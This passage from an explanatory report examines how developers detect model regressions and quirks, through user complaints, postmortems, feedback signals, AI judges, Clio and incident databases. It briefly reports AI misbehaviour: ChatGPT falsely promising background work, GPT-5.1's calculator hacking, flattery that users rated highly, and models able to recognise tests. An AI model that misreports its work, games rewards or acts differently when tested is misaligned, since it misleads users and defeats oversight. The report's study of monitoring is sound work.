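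OpenAI already had a count in November and could have broken it down by personality then, but its account mentions that step only after GPT-5.4. An earlier breakdown would have exposed a faulty reward, and the company might have cleaned GPT-5.5's training data before training began. Catching these faults early matters because the next faulty reward might teach a model a more harmful habit.

OpenAI's newer checks might catch a similar habit sooner, but only if somebody looks for it. Engineers could compare how often two models use any word in the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also describes. But an audit for misalignment could easily miss a harmless figure of speech.

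## When users say a model has got worse, how can the developer check?

If users report a specific quirk, such as mentions of goblins, the developer can count how often it occurs. A complaint that the model "got worse" is harder to check because it doesn't specify what to count. Users may mean that the model reasons badly, forgets instructions or just writes in a different tone. They are comparing today's answers with their memory of earlier ones, and usually haven't saved either. Such complaints can arise when nothing has changed, but something had changed in three well-documented cases, which involved GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2025 and 2026.

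### Why an unchanged model can seem worse

Chance alone can produce many complaints. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 80% of a programmer's tasks, and the programmer gives it 20 tasks a week. In about 3% of weeks, it will succeed on 12 or fewer. Among a million such programmers, about 32,000 would get results that bad in any given week, and some of them would conclude that the developer had changed the model.

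Users' tasks also change. People who get good results tend to try harder problems next, and a software project that a coding agent handled easily in January may be much larger by April. Expectations rise too. In July 2023, when many people believed GPT-4 had declined, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Someone who has just read that a model is getting worse may also take its next mistake as confirmation.

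The obvious check is to run the same prompts with the same settings on the old and new versions, but a small decline takes many prompts to detect. If the success rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of tasks needed on each version is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks on each version, so the programmer with 20 tasks a week would need almost three years per version. A user who is sure after a few days has probably either seen a much larger decline on the kinds of tasks they do or had bad luck.

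### Had GPT-4 declined in 2023?

OpenAI let programmers choose between dated versions of GPT-4, so outsiders could make this comparison. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions on several tasks, such as deciding whether 17,077 is prime. In the first version of their paper, the June model did much worse on the prime-number questions, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had declined.

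The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in that test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version actually checked for divisors. The change in the model's usual guess had looked like a collapse in ability because the correct answer was always "prime". The coding test was also flawed, because it marked the June version down for adding text around its code without checking whether the code was right.

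Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor probably got a different result because they had left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up more than nine in ten composites in the range. The March version could rule out 16,450 as a prime because it ends in 0, so it could do well on a random selection of composites while still guessing on numbers with no small factor.

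The revised paper also shows a clear change in GPT-4's behavior. When asked to reason step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote 4. That instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behavior, meaning what it does with a given prompt. Routine fine-tuning can change the behavior a great deal while the capabilities stay much the same. This matters to a developer because a new prompt or setting may restore a lost behavior. The distinction is less reassuring to someone whose product has stopped working. The computer scientist Vishal Misra points out in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that an unannounced change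 can make a whole application misbehave.

### Three faults at once in August 2025

A chatbot can also get worse when nobody has retrained the model. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poorer answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that Anthropic eventually found in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Claude models | Effect |
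|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, when the fix began to roll out | Sonnet 4 | Poorer answers |
| Misconfigured chips | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler fault | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

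The misdirected requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let Sonnet 4 take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers raised the share, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16%.

This fault was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages then tended to go to the same server, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague on Vertex AI noticed none.

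Averages hide this kind of fault. Suppose misdirected requests failed 20 percentage points more often than other requests. If 0.8% of traffic were misdirected, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.16 points, far too little to detect with a few thousand test tasks. If 16% were misdirected, it would rise by 3.2 points. In either case, a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would see a failure rate 20 points higher than normal.

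The compiler fault was harder to pin down because it came and went with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip, and this one sometimes mishandled a shortcut for finding the most likely next words. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

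### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, spot checks and a small first release to catch such problems. It says its tests were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished task would miss a mistake that Claude later corrected. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

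The three sets of symptoms made the reports look contradictory. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic had no good way to match reports with recent changes, and staff did not immediately see the connection. This delay seems the most avoidable. A dated list of every change, including routine ones, next to a daily count of complaints would at least have pointed to the traffic change as a possible cause.

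Detailed reports from users did help. On September 9, Anthropic used its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), to thank the people who had sent them. Three days later it undid the faulty change for Opus 3 as well, after users described problems that matched the compiler fault. Engineers could not reproduce that fault in Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too as a precaution.

Critics thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson by promising better evaluations. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), commenter Mike Hearn notes the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known answer. This is a good point, because the compiler's shortcut and the exact method should agree on the most likely word, and a program can check that without judging the quality of the model's writing. But the shortcut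 failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a unit test would have caught the bug only if it covered one of those cases. Anthropic also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which is the natural way to catch misdirected requests.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. On April 23 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again gives three causes. All three were in the product built around the models, so programmers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

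On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but most users kept the new default, and some soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

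The caching fault began on March 26. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made each edit. To save users money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. Anthropic believes the fault also made people reach their usage limits faster, because each request had to process text that the system would otherwise have stored. It released a fix on April 10.

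The third change, on April 16, was a line in the system prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

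| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect | Who was likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower default effort | People with hard tasks who kept the default |
| March 26–April 6 | Lower default effort, lost reasoning | The same people, and anyone who resumed a session after an hour |
| April 7–9 | Lost reasoning | Anyone who resumed a session after an hour |
| April 10–15 | None of the three | Perhaps people who had not installed the fix |
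| April 16–20 | Length limit | People with coding tasks that needed more explanation |

A programmer who always chose high effort and worked without long breaks could have avoided all of these problems from early March to mid-April. Another who took a long lunch each day might have found Claude much worse every afternoon from late March. Their combined posts would suggest a vague, general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also describes very different symptoms depending on when people used the product and for what.

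Anthropic began investigating in early March, but neither its tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Some staff were using a different build from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues also made the caching fault harder to reproduce, and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Afterward, it had two of its models review the same code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

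The company's early replies made matters worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users felt "gaslit", and some suspected that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but it did deliberately lower the effort setting, trading some quality for speed and fewer tokens. The suspicious users were therefore partly right about that change, even if a shortage was not the reason.

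Outside measurements from those weeks also need careful interpretation. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point gap between two models isn't evidence that Claude Code declined in March. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security issues and task completion, and it is much larger than anything Anthropic measured.

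### What one team's logs showed

The most thorough outside evidence came from people who had kept their records. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), the engineer Stella Laurenzo filed a public complaint on GitHub in early April with Ben Vanik's analysis of session logs. Claude produced Vanik's write-up, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), from the logs. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses, such as reading or editing a file.

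| Measure | January 30–February 12 | February 13–March 7 | March 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts are much better evidence than a user's memory that the model used to be better. They are dated, anyone with similar logs can repeat them, and Anthropic could look for the same shift in other users' sessions. An agent that changes a third of its files without having recently read them is behaving differently from one that does so 6% of the time.

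The explanation is weaker. The analysis ties the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users, which took effect between March 5 and 12. But in its own weekly figures, reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before both that change and the lower effort default. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default and to the launch of Opus 4.6 on February 9, when the model began setting its own thinking time. The launch fits the timing better, since it came before the February drop.

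The work had also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March, he was working on ten projects and sometimes running ten or more sessions at once. New projects may need a different mix of reading and editing. Most of the January logs were gone. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week on record to 6.3 in the second, and both weeks are classed as good in the analysis, so the ratio could vary widely while the user was still satisfied.

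A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because Vanik wrote the script in response to the bad sessions and took its phrases from them.

The analysis has the least evidence for its suggestion that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to demand. It estimated the length of the hidden reasoning hour by hour, but the striking figure for 1 a.m. comes from 13 samples. Overall, the estimates for March were lower outside working hours, the opposite of what the users' theory predicted. The estimates could also vary between hours because people do different kinds of work at different times of day.

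### What five transcripts added

After Cherny's first reply, a user sent him the feedback IDs of five sessions. He read them and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that the model was probably doing too little reasoning on some turns, and suggested a setting that fixes the amount.

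One user said the setting made a huge difference, but the person who had sent the transcripts soon reported similar failures with it on. The April postmortem doesn't list this problem among its three causes, so it is unclear whether Anthropic confirmed or fixed it. Five identifiable sessions still let an engineer discard one explanation and propose another within hours, which thousands of posts about a "dumber" Claude could not do. Anthropic credits people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" with finding the faults.

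### When the cause lies elsewhere or nobody has found one

Some apparent declines begin outside the developer's systems. In July 2026 an update to LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different companies' models, broke caching for some people who used Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock. Their spending rose two to three times for the same work, according to Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) of LiteLLM, but Claude's answers stayed correct. A customer who saw only the bill might easily have blamed Anthropic, which had caused a similar problem in March. Anthropic could have told the two cases apart by asking how the customer's requests reached the model.

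Companies have more reason to publish a postmortem when they find a fault than when they find nothing, so the well-documented cases probably make complaints that a model has got worse look better founded than they usually are. The complaints about Google's Gemini in the autumn of 2026 are an example of a less well-documented case. In October, shortly after Google announced new usage limits for free and low-cost accounts, Walker (2026) asked Android Authority's readers for their experiences in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?*. By November, more than 1,200 people had voted in a poll, and over 60% said Gemini had got worse in recent months (Walker, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*).

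The poll can't distinguish between a worse model and annoyance about the limits, and dissatisfied readers had more reason to vote. But some users complained more specifically that they could see almost no difference between Gemini's paid tiers. Google could check that by running the same prompts through each tier.

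## What can feedback buttons and automated reading of conversations reveal?

Most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot don't post about it publicly. Some press a thumbs-down button, write to support or complain to the chatbot itself, but many rephrase the question or leave. These reactions can alert a developer to a quirk that nobody has posted about. AI labs also use language models to read conversations in bulk and look for problems that users haven't reported.

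### How often users give feedback

Few users rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The programmers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese chatbot, or 0.16%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a public AI tool that reviews research papers disliked 1.0% of its comments. They may have been more willing to vote because many were probably reading criticism of their own work.

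A dislike shows which answer the user objected to and which model version wrote it, but not why. Written feedback can supply the reason, but *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that users rarely write much. Support tickets tend to come from people who need something fixed, such as lost work or a wrong bill, and few people would open one about an odd phrase. Companies seldom publish how many tickets concern a model's behavior.

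Users reveal more in the conversation itself. Hong and colleagues searched the same 40,000 sessions for other signs of dissatisfaction, using simple rules to find matches and then a language model to check them.

| What the user did | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeated the question | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the question | 4,773 |
| Replied too fast to have read the answer properly | 756 |
| Complained to the chatbot | 199 |
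| Dismissed the answer | 187 |
| Pressed the dislike button | 65 |

Users complained to the chatbot three times as often as they pressed the feedback button. But the most common signs of dissatisfaction are also the most ambiguous. For example, someone may repeat a request because the connection failed or because they want a second version of a poem.

Automated reading also misses a lot of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, mostly corrections, rephrasings and requests for clarification. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, found only 36% of that feedback, though newer models probably do better.

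The tone of users' messages is another signal. Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number that had ratings. Their program at first misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so they added a step to separate the programmer's own words from the rest of the message. Anthropic may use a similar signal in Claude Code. Code that the company accidentally leaked on March 31, 2026 appears to scan prompts for frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

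Overall satisfaction is hard to compare between products. Google's programmers sent about seven negative messages for every positive one. In ChatGPT, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The users, tasks and classifiers all differed, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT was better. A developer can learn more by applying one classifier to conversations from two releases, or to two groups of conversations from the same release.

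### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

In early 2026 OpenAI published a method for finding misbehavior that users react to but may not report. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how it works:

1. Reasoning models, which OpenAI calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations and look for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. They read only conversations whose users' settings let OpenAI use them to improve its models.
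2. For each of these conversations, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. The judge scores the severity of the problem from 0 (none) to 7.
4. Models group similar problems and summarize each group.

In one conversation the judges flagged, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before it said it couldn't do the work. In another, the user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The problem became clear only when the user came back and said all their data was gone. ChatGPT also ended eight messages in a row by asking for the same permission to continue, a habit that a test of single answers could easily miss.

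The second step is necessary because a user's mood can worsen for other reasons, even when the chatbot is right. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that Oxford researchers who studied Claude found that users tended to push back when it refused or disagreed. Judges can also attribute a mood to the wrong person. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user wanted help with increasingly desperate messages asking someone for money. The judge mistook the distress in those drafts for the user's own and flagged the conversation, which turned out to involve a possible scam.

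Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This suggests that mood is a useful place to start, but Sheahan doesn't report how common the violations were or what share of conversations showed a decline. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much the search misses. Suppose that the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations. If violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, the share of all violating conversations that the search can reach is:

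(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 9.5%

The search would skip the conversations containing the other 90%. That would matter less for a quirk that annoys most people who encounter it, since some of its cases would still be among the 9.5%.

Stronger judges did better. GPT-5's severity scores were closer to those of human experts than the older o3's were, and o3 beat the still older o1. GPT-5 also found more of the real problems for a given number of false alarms. But OpenAI deliberately made problems more common in this test than they are in real use, which makes false alarms look like less of a problem than they would be in practice. If 1 conversation in 1,000 had a real problem, a judge that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would raise about twelve false alarms for every real problem it found.

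As a check, OpenAI compared what the judges found in different models' conversations. GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o, because it was less colloquial, but it made fewer untrue statements and handled disallowed content better. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow and honesty. Although the judges had not been told what to look for, their findings matched release notes and social media posts.

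That is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences between models, but weaker evidence that they would find a new quirk before users do, because people had already noticed these differences. Sheahan's short account doesn't mention two other quirks that came with GPT-5.1, calculator hacking and more frequent mentions of goblins. A search for worsening user moods could easily miss both, because neither was likely to upset users.

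### Clio and the limits of private reading

Anthropic took a different approach with Clio, a tool it described in December 2024 that summarizes what happens across many conversations so that employees don't have to read them. A model first describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A program groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information.

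In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats with known topics, Clio identified the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so reading ten million would cost roughly $4,900. Anthropic has used Clio to watch for unexpected problems when it launches new features. Clio also found a network of automated accounts producing spam, which wasn't visible in any single conversation.

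To find a quirk, an analyst would need to group conversations by what Claude did rather than by topic, since a group of chats about taxes can contain both good and bad answers. Clio allows this, but its privacy rules discard small groups, which makes rare quirks hard to see. A quirk that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million. If the minimum group size were 50, Clio would discard those ten cases even if it had grouped them all together.

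Lowering the minimum would expose more about individual users, and the existing protections aren't perfect. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) added fake chats to a local copy of Clio, which let them extract medical details from up to 65% of the invented conversations they targeted. Mathematical privacy guarantees would be stronger, but Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written summaries.

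Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. In a 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind them. The teams tried their questions on public chats first, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. A developer counting a suspected quirk with such a tool would have the same problem, so it would also need some conversations that people are allowed to read.

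### What tests and staged releases can find

Automated reading is most useful for problems nobody has thought to test for. A test suite can check repeatedly for a known behavior before release, but a model may act differently if it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

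Williams and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common in a new release. When the rate changed by at least half, OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, while replaying real conversations with the new model did so in 12 of 13. Real conversations can therefore improve testing before release as well as monitoring afterward.

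A/B tests can detect small changes in common behavior, but they are poor at finding rare quirks through ratings. Suppose users normally dislike 0.16% of conversations, and a new version has a quirk that appears in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and makes a dislike ten times as likely. The overall dislike rate would rise only to 0.1614%. The developer would need about 120 million conversations on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two versions. A developer who already knew what the quirk was could count it directly and would need far fewer conversations.

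A staged release limits the damage while the developer watches for trouble. If 1% of a chatbot's ten million daily answers came from a new version, a quirk that appeared in 1 of every 100,000 of its answers would occur about once a day. A person or program would still have to recognize that one case among the day's 100,000 answers.

| Method | Quirks it finds best | Quirks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
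| Test suites | Known behaviors, before release | Behaviors nobody listed, or that stop when the model recognizes a test |
| A/B tests | Common changes in something the developer measures | Rare quirks, and ones that users like |
| Staged releases | Severe or frequent faults | Rare quirks, and ones outside the first group's uses |
| Automated reading | Unlisted problems that show in the text | Problems the judge can't recognize or the text doesn't show |
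| User complaints | Conspicuous or costly problems, including delayed harm | Problems users don't notice or don't mind |

These methods work better together. For example, a developer could have judges read conversations from both halves of an A/B test, then investigate any kind of problem that is more common in the new version.

### Can automated reading replace complaints?

There is a good case that developers will need complaints less as automated reading improves. Automated judges can read conversations from people who would never complain, at low cost and in many languages. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems that users didn't seem to have noticed, and the results suggest that judges will improve as models do. Developers probably shouldn't have to wait for complaints to find frequent problems that show clearly in a conversation.

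But current judges miss many answers that users dislike. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 1,000 answers that had drawn positive reactions and 1,000 that had drawn negative ones. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, identified 89% of the liked answers but only 62% of the disliked ones. All 26 models rated answers too favorably. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because users often disliked an answer for being wordy or insensitive, while models tend to look more for factual errors.

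Hong and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 17,000 user-rated answers, and it recognized 72% of the bad ones. Ratings from feedback buttons improved this automated judge, so a developer that stopped collecting them would lose a way to correct its judges.

Judges may also miss the same errors as the model they are checking. To test this, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers to 500 difficult questions and put four kinds of error into each, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code. They then asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%.

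The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's answers in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose the correct answer 88% of the time when it could fix the same error alone, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. A model that can't find an error alone is therefore also worse at recognizing the correction, though the blind spot was partial, since Gemini still chose correctly in most cases.

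In a similar comparison based on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the apparently corrected answer in only 34% to 54% of cases. These figures are less reliable because people often disagreed with the automated decision about whether an answer had fixed the problem. By an automated count, only 48% of the real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has corrected the chatbot without revealing a fault.

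### Harm that does not show in the conversation

Users sometimes like answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, belief distortion, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

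A search for worsening moods would probably miss many of these conversations, and using the ratings as a reward could make the behavior more common, as happened with ChatGPT's flattery. Automated reading can find such conversations if the judges look for the harm directly, as Sharma and colleagues did. But someone has to think of that harm first, whereas a relative who sees a user acting on a delusion can report it even if the user is delighted with the chatbot.

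Developers also can't read every conversation. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from large business customers and the API. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published Clio results. A quirk that affects only uploaded spreadsheets or one company's customer-service bot could therefore be missing from the data, however good the judge is. The company that runs the bot can see its own conversations and may notice the quirk first. Encounters between pedestrians and robotaxis produce no conversations for a judge to read.

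Other harm becomes clear only after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent personal messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, and many of them regretted it. The researchers could see this regret only because the users returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. The researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to another, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time.

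Many dissatisfied users don't return. Hong and colleagues found that in a sample of 2,000 complaints made to the Chinese chatbot, more than 83% of conversations ended immediately when the chatbot responded poorly. If a user discovers in April that a chatbot's tax advice in January was wrong, they may be the only person who can trace the error to the chatbot, and the developer will learn of it only if they complain.

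## What do public AI incident databases add?

Developers usually don't publish the complaints they receive. Public incident databases collect cases from news stories, court papers and regulators' documents, and anyone can search them to see whether a similar problem has happened before, perhaps at another company.

Most of these databases are organized around incidents, which are single events, such as a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A quirk is a kind of flaw, meaning a repeatable behavior or weakness that may cause many incidents or none that anybody notices. A database can therefore hold plenty of evidence of a fleet-wide quirk without making the quirk visible.

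### How an entry gets in

| Collection | Size | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About 1,700 numbered incidents by September 2026 | Public sources that people submit and editors review |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | About 17,000 incidents and hazards by September 2026 | News articles sorted by language models |
| The Machine Record | At least 960 case numbers by early December 2026 | News reports and official documents about robots |
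| NHTSA's crash data | Thousands of reports since 2021 | Companies that must report crashes under the Standing General Order |

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. According to the database, contributors found some early entries by searching Google and reading promising links on the first three pages of results. By September 2026, its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* featured Incident 1697.

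Anyone can now submit a source, such as a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to check that the source describes a specific event that an AI system helped cause and that did harm or nearly did. The editor adds the source to an existing incident or creates a new one, with a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the developer, the operator, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The incident record has no separate field for the software version.

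These rules exclude many quirks. A wrong answer from a chatbot usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it, and a problem that affects many people still has to cause harm to count. For example, Atherton and McGregor would exclude a chatbot outage that thousands of people report unless it had serious consequences. ChatGPT's goblins would presumably be excluded too. The AI Incident Database has a separate category for "issues", defined as alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected, which could include a dangerous quirk that hasn't hurt anyone.

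The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all the work of building its incident collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and two OpenAI models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, industry, harm type and severity. This automation explains why the OECD collection is ten times as large as the AI Incident Database, although the OECD collection also includes hazards.

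The Machine Record covers commercial robots, from robotaxis to factory arms. A case needs reports from two independent news sites or one document from a regulator or court. The case *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, for example, rests on a single record from the US workplace safety regulator. The Machine Record links to saved copies of its sources and lets companies publish a reply.

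Of the four collections, only NHTSA's crash reports have a field for the driving system's version. But companies can ask the agency to withhold the version as confidential, and it is often missing from the public files.

### The school bus quirk in two databases

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1300* covers Waymo's school bus violations. The title describes cars that "Reportedly Passed Stopped School Buses at Least 19 Times", so readers can see that the behavior recurred. The three attached news stories are from Reuters, USA Today and BGR. The database's copy of the Reuters story also mentions the five violations after Waymo said it had updated the software.

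The entry is less helpful for seeing which cases belong together. The 19 violations all come from Austin. Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) reports at least six more in Atlanta by mid-December 2025, which brought the known total to at least 25. The entry's title and description mention only Texas, although the USA Today story refers to Atlanta. The attached reports also don't cover the January 12, 2026 violation that the NTSB is investigating.

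The entry's date, December 4, 2025, is also misleading. It is the day of the Reuters story, more than two weeks after every affected car had the fix, but 14 of Austin's 19 cases happened before the fix began to reach the cars. Someone who sorted incidents by date to see whether the update had worked would wrongly count those 14 as failures after the fix. Under the current guide, editors should use the date of the event or the earliest harm if they can establish it.

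The AI Incident Database's own links don't lead to the missing cases. The database has a category for variants, which are separate incidents with the same system and similar causes and harms, but none are listed for Incident 1300. The "similar incidents" shown for it, which a program chooses by comparing text, are a Pony.ai crash, a Cruise crash and a fatal Tesla crash, none of which involved Waymo's software. A reader would do better to look up Waymo's driving system by name, since the database groups incidents that way. But a name can cover years of different releases, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system is technically the same in 2026 as in 2022.

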